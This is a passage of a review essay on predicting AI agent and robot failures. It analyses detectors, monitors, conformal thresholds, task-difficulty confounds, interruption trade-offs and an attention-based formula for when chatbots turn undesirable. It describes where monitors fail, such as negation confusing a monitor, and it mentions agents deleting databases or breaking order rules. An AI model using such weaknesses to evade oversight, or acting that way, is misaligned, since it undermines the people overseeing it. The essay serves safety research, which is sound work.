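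One remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples, but the classifier can still miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble its known classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, because they resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A researcher who tested it only on bottles and cans would have wrongly concluded that it handles unseen objects.

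Outlier exposure has the same weakness. In Li and colleagues' test, training with photographs of other objects improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new kinds of object, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. This training also reduced the classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%, because the classifier had learned to assign low confidence to too many images.

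Knowledge of the test outliers can influence a detector even if none of them are in its training data. A researcher may try several thresholds, layers or scores and keep whichever separates the test outliers best. The gain of more than 10 percentage points from choosing the right features shows how large this effect can be. Researchers also compare published methods on the same few datasets, so the field may favor methods that suit those outliers. Large models pretrained on internet images have probably been trained on many of the objects that count as unfamiliar in a benchmark.

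It is fairer to tune a detector on one kind of outlier and score it on a clearly different kind. The same applies to staged failures of AI agents. If a monitor is tuned on agents that delete files with one command, testing it on agents that delete them with another reveals little about how well it detects unseen kinds of failure.

### Robot failure detectors that have seen only successes

Robots are a more relevant test than photographs because their actions can go wrong over time. Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, nearly all of which succeed, so their builders have plenty of examples of success but few of failure.

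Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors only on successful runs. In their most consistent method, a neural network learns to turn each observation, which combines camera images with the robot's position, into a list of numbers that resembles random noise. The score is the sum of the squares of these numbers. It stays near its usual value when the observation is familiar, but unfamiliar observations tend to produce numbers that are too large, which raises the score.

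They then set a threshold that changes during the run, using conformal prediction, which controls false alarms without assuming a particular distribution. They first calculate the average score of successful runs at each moment. For each run in a separate set of successful runs, they record the largest amount by which the score rose above that average. Suppose this set has 19 runs. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest rise, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the others. Setting the threshold at the average plus the largest of the 19 rises therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

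The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and two tasks with real robot arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. None of the failure types appeared in the training data. In some tests, the researchers also moved a camera during the run, added a blue spatula beside the towel, or used a green towel instead of the usual white or grey.

Balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. If false alarms had stayed at the 5% target, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean catching 57% of failures. Even these figures overstate practical performance, because they use whichever score worked best in each setting, and an operator would have to choose one in advance.

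The guarantee on false alarms also failed to hold when conditions changed. On the real robots, thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes led most methods to flag nearly every successful run. Many of these runs were slow or jerky, so Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Setting new thresholds from successful runs under the changed conditions helped, but the operator has to collect those runs first.

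The alarms usually came before a successful run would have finished, but that doesn't show that they came before the failure. In Xu and colleagues' illustrated examples, the score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper or the robot dropped a hammer, so the alarms detected failures that were already under way.

### Tasks left out of training

A detector that learns from failures can be more specific, but it may not work on tasks it was not trained on. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Their detector converts the model's activations at each step into a risk score between 0 and 1, and one version keeps a running total of these scores. They trained the detector on successful and failed runs of some tasks, chose its settings using those same tasks, and tested it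 on others.

In simulation, this version had an average AUROC of 0.81 on the training tasks and 0.78 on the new ones. On a real robot arm, its AUROC was 0.87 on the ten training tasks and 0.64 on the three new ones.

Although the tasks were new, the robot often failed in familiar ways. In one set of simulated tests, its movements usually became unstable and the arm drifted into odd positions, whatever the task. The activations during these failures fell into the same region, so a detector could learn that region from one task and recognise it in another. On the real robot, failures were more varied and the activations showed no such common region, which Gu and colleagues think explains the weaker results. This is discouraging for detecting new kinds of failure, because the detector transferred best where the failures were most alike.

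The best method also changed from one robot model and set of simulated tasks to another, as these AUROCs on new tasks show.

| Method | π0-FAST on LIBERO | π0 on LIBERO | π0 on SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| STAC (disagreement between successive plans) | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Variation in planned gripper movements | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| SAFE, adding up risks | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

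False alarms exceeded the target in three of the five combinations of robot model and tasks, again because the new tasks differed from those used to set the threshold.

Gu and colleagues also compared the alarms with when a person watching the recording would have intervened, and many alarms came earlier. For one robot model in simulation, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, at a setting meant to allow false alarms in 15% of successful runs. An alarm that early can hardly depend on a mistake the robot has made. It probably reflects a difficult starting position or a task at which the robot often fails. This can still be useful, since an operator could refuse the task, but the alarm predicts difficulty rather than detecting that this particular run is going wrong.

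### Predicting what the next actions will do

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, try to give earlier warning by predicting how the robot's camera images will change. Their monitor, called ReAP, scores the current images. It also uses the robot's next planned actions to predict changes in the image features, and scores the predicted result before the robot moves. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. The prediction covers only one control step for the robot model OpenVLA and ten for the others.

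The researchers trained ReAP on both successes and failures. The main test used new runs of tasks that were already in the training data, and the researchers did not hold back any type of failure from training. At one threshold, ReAP caught 62 of OpenVLA's 75 failures and raised false alarms on 21 of its 75 successful runs. With a different robot model, π0, it caught 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms on 3 of 90 successful runs.

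A vision-language model estimated when each failure began so that lead time could be measured. The next table compares several detectors on the π0 runs, with results averaged over five threshold settings. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published counts of failures caught and the balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Trained on failures? | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Average alarm time, as a share of the run |
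|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger (uncertain actions) | No | 99% | 93% | 12% before the failure began |
| STAC | No | 94% | 78% | 8% before |
| ReAP | Yes | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |
| SAFE, adding up risks | Yes | 84% | 11% | 2% after |
| Xu and colleagues' noise score | No | 84% | 12% | 10% after |
| FIPER (unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions) | No | 85% | 12% | 18% after |

Diff-DAgger warned earliest, but it flagged nearly every run, so its lead time is of little use. ReAP was the only detector in the table that warned early on average and raised few false alarms. Its average lead for OpenVLA was 8% of the run, or about 43 of 535 video frames. These averages leave out the failures that a detector missed, and the starting times are estimates. A false-alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for rare catastrophes, because nearly every alarm would be false.

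The noise score did surprisingly well in this table for a method trained without failures. But on OpenVLA it detected only about 23 of 75 failures, and its balanced accuracy of 0.53 was close to chance. Liu and colleagues also used a validation set to choose how to calculate the thresholds for most detectors, so known failures had some influence on the comparison.

ReAP's image detector worked best when its threshold depended on the fraction of the run completed, but a live monitor cannot calculate this fraction exactly until the run ends. With a threshold based instead on the number of steps so far, the detector's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

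Liu and colleagues also left three of ten tasks out of training. ReAP's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.77 in the main test to 0.68, and its small lead over the other detectors was within the variation between repeated runs. The new tasks were still not completely unseen, because the researchers used successful runs of them to set the thresholds. When they kept the tasks the same and moved the monitor to a different robot model, balanced accuracy was 0.82 from OpenVLA to π0 and 0.68 in the other direction.

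Neither Gu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained a detector on some types of failure and tested it on others. Doing so would show much more directly whether different failures share precursors. Gu and colleagues' recordings include arms that freeze and objects that slip from the gripper, so a researcher could label the failures by type, train on one type and test on the other without running the robot again.

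## Experiments that predict failure from an agent's actions

Researchers have tested monitors on tens of thousands of recorded agent runs. The monitors read the agent's commands, its tools' replies and its written comments. The failures in these tests are again ordinary, and someone could retry the task after any of them. The experiments therefore measure how early a monitor can recognise that a run is going badly, not how early it can recognise an approaching catastrophe.

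### Turning final outcomes into step-by-step warnings

A recorded run usually has a single label, success or failure, but a monitor has to estimate the risk at every step. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the run's outcome to label each step. A step is dangerous if the run failed and ended within H further steps, where H is a chosen horizon. All other steps, including every step of a successful run, are safe. With H = 3, a failed run of 20 steps has safe labels on the first 16 steps and dangerous labels on the last four. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run is labeled dangerous.

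The PrefixGuard monitor turns each step into a short record of what the agent did, which tool it used and what result it got. It uses the words in this record to assign the step to one of 16 or 32 event types, which it learns during training. A small neural network carries a summary of earlier events from step to step and estimates the probability that the run will fail within the horizon, so the same event can lead to different estimates depending on what came before it.

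In one recorded run, a customer-service agent tried to restore picture messaging on a phone. It repeated several repairs but never changed the network mode from 2G. PrefixGuard raised an alarm at step 13, and the run failed at step 20. In a successful run that began the same way, the agent checked the network mode and switched to a newer one.

Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, as Xu and colleagues did for robots, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Across the horizons, PrefixGuard caught an average of 56% of failed runs on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, and 93% on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Its results on the other two benchmarks were in between. The next table compares the shortest horizon with the unlimited one. The lead is the part of the run left after the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed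 failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs caught | False-alarm rate | Average lead, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench | Unlimited | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 70% | 10% | 56% |
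| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 88% | 11% | 62% |

How early a method warns of failure matters as much as how many failures it catches. A much simpler method, which looks for unusual combinations of tool calls, caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its average lead there was only 4% to 8% of the run. WebArena runs average about nine steps, so a 4% lead would be less than half a step.

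Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on kinds of failure that were also in its training data. They held out no kind of failure, and they made sure that every task in the test set also appeared in the training set. TerminalBench has only 89 tasks, so the monitor was trained on an average of about 270 runs of each. They acknowledge that they have not measured its performance on unseen tasks or agents.

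Labels based on outcomes can also miss harmful behaviour in runs that succeed. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules and found that 21 broke at least one, for example by trying to change an order whose status no longer allowed it. In training, PrefixGuard would treat every step of such a run as safe. If the aim is to prevent a forbidden action, the labels have to record that action.

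In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) label the steps of a failed run as dangerous starting from the first critical error that the agent never corrected. A language model reads the run to find this error. Earlier steps are labelled safe because many successful runs begin in the same way. In a check against human labels on 150 runs, the model placed 80% of these errors within one step of the human choice.

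Their monitor counts visible signs of trouble, such as repeated actions, loops and error messages. It also asks the agent several times what it intends to do, how it will do it and what it expects to happen, and measures how far the answers agree. The researchers trained and tested the predictors on separate tasks. Combining the trouble counts with the agreement between answers gave AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the agent's model and the benchmark. The predictors also worked on categories of website left out of training.

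This is a harder test of transfer than PrefixGuard's, but the labels train the monitor for a different goal. A step counts as dangerous only once the agent has made the critical error, so the monitor learns to recognise that a run has already gone wrong. That leaves time to save an ordinary task, but if the critical error is deleting a database, the labels begin too late to help prevent it.

### When an agent's confidence becomes informative

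A monitor can also use the agent's own stated confidence. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early this confidence predicts failure in research tasks that require many web searches. Five models answered 646 questions from three benchmarks, eight times each. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and the researchers also calculated how uncertain each model was about the text it was producing.

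At the end of a run, stated confidence separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal scored above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and combining five signals did not help.

An alarm based on such a weak signal would be nearly useless. If it went off whenever confidence was below 80 at the halfway point, it would catch 62% of failures, but only 68% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm that went off on every run would be correct 62% of the time, because 62% of all runs failed. These averages imply that the alarm with a threshold of 80 would also flag about half of the successful runs. At the end of the run, a threshold of 90 caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the alarms were correct.

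Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to path switching, in which the agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors and gave confidences of 70 and 65. It then dropped that search for one that included the Nobel Prize, found the right man and finished with a confidence of 95.

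On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. The correlation also rose within groups of easy, medium and hard questions, so differences in difficulty do not fully explain the increase.

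The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of switching, because the steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has more evidence. An observer also cannot know during the run whether a switch will be the last.

The wording of the confidence question may also be a problem. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues asked how likely the next step was to find relevant information, rather than how likely the final answer was to be correct. But when they asked one model about the final answer instead, its confidence was still uninformative early on and became much more informative near the end.

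Confidence was a better predictor in coding tasks. On TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a computer, AUROCs halfway through a run ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Only half of the runs examined there contained a switch. Li and colleagues suggest that commands make lasting changes, so an agent cannot abandon an approach as easily as it can abandon a web search. If they are right, early signals may be more informative where irreversible damage is possible, though the damage may already be done by the time the signal appears.

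Li and colleagues had a second language model read one agent's unfinished BrowseComp runs and judge the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated failed searches. For most of each run, this monitor predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence did.

| Share of the run completed | Agent's confidence (AUROC) | Outside monitor (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
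| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

This result is promising, but it covers only one agent and one benchmark. The halfway point is also unknown during a live run, and ReAP's thresholds had the same problem. If failing runs tend to last longer, they have more steps before the halfway point in which a search can fail, so the number of failed searches partly reflects the outcome itself.

### When a monitor recognises the task instead of the failure

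A more serious problem affects most of these scores. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore what the agent does and give every run of the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9.

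Ten failed and ten successful runs make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half correct. In the remaining pair, the failure is on the easy task and the success is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. But among runs of the same task it is 0.5, because the predictor gives them all the same score.

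In general, the usual pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model working on the same task. It is 0.18 in the example but tiny in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was at most 0.00068. If a monitor went from guessing on these pairs to ranking them all correctly, and its other comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

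In 80,036 runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.945 when all tasks were pooled. Within tasks, its AUROC was 0.5, equal to chance, because it gives all of a model's runs on a task the same score. The researchers also trained predictors on what the agent did in its first few turns and tested them on tasks left out of training.

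| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

In another collection, of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, AUROC within tasks stayed at about 0.5 between two and twenty turns into a run. Published monitors did no better early on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one, Automata, and closely reproduced its published pooled score, but its AUROC within tasks was 0.51 after one turn. Another monitor had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so that score can only have reflected the task. Probes of a model's activations were also close to chance early in the run.

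Results from the rebuilt monitor also confirm the problem with measuring progress as a share of the finished run. Its AUROC was 0.63 after 25% of the run, but 0.57 when the researchers stopped every run after a fixed number of turns, which gave the monitor about the same amount to read. Predicting failure from the run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

Failures were also harder to predict for more capable agents. Across 17 models, AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause. But a strong agent may fail because of a choice it makes after the fifth turn, and no monitor could find evidence of that choice in the first five. Results from weak agents could therefore make current agents' failures seem more predictable than they are.

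Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a fixed computing budget to find out how accurate a monitor must be for early stopping to help. Stopping a bad run early saves computing time for another task, but stopping a good run wastes the work already done. Early stopping increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 with the larger of two budgets, or 0.93 with the smaller one. Actual early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing which tasks to attempt worked far better. In one test, the agent solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn with the same budget.

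The required figures apply to saving computing time, where a missed failure wastes only a few steps. By the cost-loss rule, a much less accurate monitor could be worth its false alarms if each miss meant a catastrophe. But a monitor with an AUROC of 0.5 gives no information about whether a run will fail, however much is at stake.

In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) found the same problem with newer coding agents. Seven models each attempted 500 real software issues once. A score based on how many of 16 other models failed the issue predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that used the first 20 steps of a run had an AUROC of about 0.62, and adding them to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve the pooled AUROC.

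The predictors' risk scores depended partly on which model produced the run, as well as on the issue. When a weaker model failed an issue that a stronger one solved, the predictors rated the failed run riskier about 68% of the time. When the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, they did so only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. A predictor that detected real signs of failure should have beaten chance in both cases.

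This confusion can lead to the wrong response. Suppose half of all issues are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nine in ten failures then occur on hard issues, where a retry works only 10% of the time. The rest occur on easy issues, where a retry works 90% of the time. An alarm based on difficulty flags the failures on hard issues, which a retry seldom fixes, and misses those on easy issues, which it usually would. In a smaller set of repeated runs by two older models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue, so failures that a retry could fix are common.

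Both studies tested fairly simple predictors and some published monitors, but a more capable language model reading the whole run might find more. Their criticism still applies to the monitors described above, since a pooled score does not distinguish detecting failing runs from recognising hard tasks. It applies especially to PrefixGuard, because its test tasks also appear in training. On τ²-Bench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated each run's risk from the outcomes of the same model's other attempts at the same task. This gave an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 18 groups of runs they examined, without using any information from the run itself. Differences in task difficulty may partly explain PrefixGuard's long leads with an unlimited horizon, since a monitor that recognises a difficult task can raise its alarm at the first step.

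As with SAFE's first-step alarms, knowing that a task is risky can help an operator decide whether to start it, but not when to stop a run. For a new kind of catastrophe, there is no record of how often each task has caused it, so the operator would need another way to tell which tasks are risky.

### A wrong record of the world before a wrong action

An agent may fail because it has lost track of its situation. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested this in three simulated environments. Agents moved objects between containers, found their way through rooms with locked doors, or called tools that needed the results of earlier calls. After every step, the agent updated a written record of the world, and the simulator kept the true state for comparison.

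Song and Cai made the tasks harder by adding more things to track and more conditions that an action had to meet. Success rates fell abruptly. In the task with movable objects, one model succeeded every time at the smallest size and failed every time when there were four times as many things to track. They compare this drop to water reaching its boiling point. But they changed the size between tasks, not gradually during a run, so the result does not show critical slowing down in an agent that is approaching failure.

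They then checked whether the record or the actions failed first. They counted the record as failed when its average agreement with the true state over the last few steps fell below half. They counted an action as failed if the conditions for it were not met, such as when the agent tried to open a door without the key. Across two models and three environments, the record failed first in 71% to 78% of the collapsed runs they analysed. In nearly all the others, the record and the action failed at the same step. The record's median lead was two steps.

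Agreement began to fall before the record crossed that limit. Three steps before the first invalid action, it averaged between 79% and 88%. It then fell at each step, reaching between 37% and 46% at the invalid action. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm earlier by using a stricter limit, but it would probably flag more runs in which the agent makes a small mistake and recovers.

These figures don't measure how many false alarms such a monitor would raise, because Song and Cai calculated the order of events only for runs that collapsed and in which both the record and an action failed. Boettiger and Hastings showed with simulated populations that looking only at collapses can be misleading. Some successful agents may also have had poor records for a while, and a fair test would count them.

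A live monitor would also need another way to learn the true state, since no simulator provides it outside the laboratory. Part of the state is often easy to check. For instance, before an agent deletes a database that it has recorded as a test copy, ordinary software could check whether customers are using it. This would not require an earlier example of the disaster, but someone would have to decide in advance which facts to check.

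An invalid action is also a poor stand-in for a catastrophe, because a computer will carry out a valid command to delete the wrong database. In a follow-up paper, Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, found that agents can continue to take valid actions after their beliefs about the task have become wrong. A monitor that checks only whether each command is valid would miss these cases, but one that checks the agent's beliefs might detect them.

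The follow-up also supports the suspicion that staged failures are easier to predict than natural ones. When the researchers deliberately put an agent under stress in a puzzle, the amount of stress predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. Pressure that arose naturally in customer-service tasks predicted later failure only modestly.

### When an interruption does more good than harm

Even an accurate alarm can make an agent perform worse, because the interruption may spoil a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a simple condition for when interruptions help. Let p be the share of runs that fail without interruptions, r the share of those failing runs that the interruptions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they spoil. The success rate then changes by

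p × r − (1 − p) × d

The first part is the gain from rescued runs, and the second is the loss from spoiled ones. The gain is larger when p × r + p × d > d, or

p > d / (r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with an agent that failed about 89% of the time. In a pilot test on 50 tasks, interruptions turned about 12% of the failing runs into successes and about 56% of the successful runs into failures. Interruptions should therefore help when the failure rate is above 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, as it was for this agent.

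Of 1,000 such runs, 890 would fail without interruptions and 110 would succeed. The interruptions would rescue about 107 runs and spoil about 62, for a net gain of 45 successes, or 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best method raised the success rate by 2.8 points. If the same rates applied to an agent that failed only half the time, interruptions would rescue 60 runs in 1,000 and spoil 280.

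The estimate of d is rough, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time has only five or six successes in 50 tasks. If d were actually 100%, the threshold would be 89%, about the same as the failure rate, and the expected gain would disappear. The more often an agent fails, the fewer successes a pilot provides for estimating d.

The interruptions came from a critic, a small language model that estimated the risk of failure at each step. When the risk was high, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to what the agent read. On new tasks of the kinds it had trained on, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. But on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the interruptions reduced one model's success rate from 64% to 38%. For another model, the best variant made no difference.

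The AUROC of 0.94 pools different tasks, so it may largely reflect differences in their difficulty. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have raised success by just four to eight points. Letting the agent finish two runs and always choosing the better one could have raised it by seven to eleven points. When the actual critic did harm on HotPotQA, it had usually interrupted in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. The agent then abandoned its answer and started unnecessary searches.

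Li and colleagues also compared two ways of responding to low confidence in their research agents. One paused the agent to reconsider whenever its confidence fell during the run. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was low, restarted the task and told it that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps, for both models and all three benchmarks they tested.

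Waiting until the end works only if the failure is recoverable, and so does undoing the last action. Before an irreversible action, the software has to hold the action back until someone has checked it. The rule for when to interrupt also has to change, because it treats one rescued run as worth the same as one spoiled run. If a catastrophe does K times as much harm as a spoiled run, interrupting is worthwhile when

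K × p × r > (1 − p) × d

Suppose one run in 100,000 would end in catastrophe. With the rates from ALFWorld, K would have to be at least 470,000, because the interruptions spoil so many good runs and rescue so few bad ones. But if an alarm ends the run, r is the share of catastrophes that the monitor catches in time, and d is at most the false-alarm rate. For the monitor in the base-rate example, which catches 99% of catastrophes and flags 1% of harmless runs, K only has to be about 1,000. The operator could lower that figure by having a person review each stopped run and resume the harmless ones, since a short delay does less harm than an abandoned task.

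## Forecasts from a model's internals and from rare outputs

A monitor that reads only an agent's actions can't detect a problem until something goes visibly wrong. A chatbot may start with fluent, correct answers and then turn to harmful ones, and *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) notes that users may not check anything until the harm is done. Measurements of the model's internals might reveal the turn sooner. Before releasing a model, developers can also try to estimate how likely it is to produce an output that never appeared in testing.

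### A formula for when a chatbot turns

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, derived a formula for how many acceptable outputs a chatbot will produce before an undesirable one. The formula is based on attention, the operation in which a language model weights each piece of earlier text and combines the pieces to determine what comes next.

The formula uses three vectors (lists of numbers): C for the conversation so far, B for desirable output and D for undesirable output. A language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and changes that vector from layer to layer. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) defines C as the average of these vectors over the whole conversation, read from a late layer. For a question about the shape of the Earth, B is the average for six phrases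 such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for six such as "The Earth is flat".

The dot product of two vectors, written C·D, multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results. It is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. In the simplified model behind the formula, the next output is whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with the current mix of earlier text. The number of desirable outputs before the turn is approximately

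n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

Two signs decide which of three cases applies.

- If C·(D − B) is positive, the conversation already leans towards D, so the undesirable output comes at once and n* is 0.
- If C·(D − B) is negative but B·(D − B) is positive, the model starts with B, but every B it produces moves the mix closer to D. The turn comes after n* outputs.
- If both are negative, every desirable output makes another one more likely, and the model never turns.

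Anyone using the formula has to check the signs first, because the fraction can be negative both for a conversation that has already turned and for one that never will.

Suppose B = (1, 0) and D = (1.5, 1). Then D − B = (0.5, 1) and B·(B − D) = −0.5. If C = (1, −1), then C·(D − B) = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the fraction is 1. The exponential is exp(0) = 1, so n* = 1. If C = (1, −2), the fraction is −1.5 / −0.5 = 3 and the exponential is still 1, so n* = 3. In both cases, the attention weights are equal for the conversation and each of the model's own outputs, so the mix is a plain average. The next table uses the second case.

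| Desirable outputs so far | Average vector | Dot product with B | Dot product with D | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −2) | 1 | −0.5 | B |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | B |
| 2 | (1, −0.67) | 1 | 0.83 | B |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | D (a tie counts as a turn) |

The exponential matters when the model's attention is unequal. With C = (2, −2), the conversation gets about 2.7 times the weight of each desirable output. The fraction is 2, so n* is about 2 × 2.7 = 5.4, and the turn comes after six outputs.

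The turn happens because the original conversation makes up less and less of what the model attends to. When C = (1, −2), the model turns once that share falls to a quarter. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the calculation to many layers. Each layer adds some of the original prompt back, so the prompt's share falls more slowly and the turn comes later. They concede that the earlier picture, with a single attention unit, involves "massive over-simplifications". Its count of outputs should not be taken literally for a model with dozens of layers.

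The delayed turn in the second case also requires D to be longer than B, because two vectors of equal length can never satisfy B·D > B·B. Many language models rescale their vectors to a standard length before each attention step, which could remove this difference in length. To address such concerns, Johnson and Huo ran a full layer, including the rescaling, with 50 random settings. The undesirable output appeared within 12 steps every time, and in 40 of the 50 runs it came at step five, compared with step four for attention alone. This is some reassurance, but the layer's weights were random instead of trained, and the vectors had already produced a turn in the simpler calculation.

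In the original version, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), the formula predicted a turn after ten outputs, and a simulation of one attention unit gave the same number. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real chatbots behave this way. In the same paper, Johnson and Huo concluded that saying "please" to a chatbot hardly affects when it turns, because polite words should have almost no dot product with either kind of answer.

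### What the 19 correct forecasts measured

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven language models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the turn would come immediately or later in 19 of the 21 cases. Coin tosses would do that well about once in 9,000 attempts.

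Sorting cases into "immediately" and "later" requires only the sign of C·(D − B), so the score is not evidence that the formula can predict how many outputs come before a delayed turn. That number is what would provide lead time.

The researchers also used the vectors to determine the actual outcome, recording a turn at the first step where the text so far had at least as large a dot product with D as with B. The forecast used the same comparison after the model had generated one token, so for immediate turns the forecast and the outcome were nearly the same measurement.

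Johnson and Huo also ran a check that avoids this circularity. For the six smaller models, they classified the generated sentences by meaning, without using the vectors, and the two methods agreed in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements were false alarms caused by negation. A phrase and its negation share most of their words, so their vectors lie close together. A monitor with this weakness might confuse an agent's plan to delete a database with a promise not to delete it.

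A coin toss is also a weak baseline. If 17 of the 21 turns had been immediate, for example, a forecaster who always answered "immediately" would have been right 81% of the time. All six smaller models leaned towards D on both the flat-Earth and the vaccine question, so someone who knew only the question could have made the same forecast in those 12 cases without looking inside a model. Monitors that recognise a hard task instead of a failing run have a similar problem. The cases are also not independent, because they come from putting three questions to related models. Huo and Johnson list both class imbalance and dependence among their caveats.

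This test can't establish a useful false-alarm rate because it included only one harmless control question, about the capital of France, which the score leaves out. A monitor for a deployed chatbot would need to raise no alarms in many thousands of ordinary conversations, including ones that mention vaccines or violence for good reasons.

The result also depends on which layer the monitor reads the vectors from. In Pythia-12B, the largest of the seven models, C·(D − B) for the flat-Earth question was slightly negative in the first few layers, which would have predicted a correct answer. It then became positive and grew to 405 times its early size by the last layer, compared with 25 times for the question about France. Johnson and Huo interpret this as the model building the contrast between the two answers as it computes. A developer would have to find out, for each new model, which layers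 are late enough to give reliable predictions.

The main test always took the model's most probable next token, but chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so their output can move back and forth between B and D. In the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, more randomness did not make the output steadily less orderly, because stable patterns returned at intermediate settings. When tokens are chosen partly at random, a single predicted turning point is less useful than a probability at each step.

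### Publication and the tests on commercial chatbots

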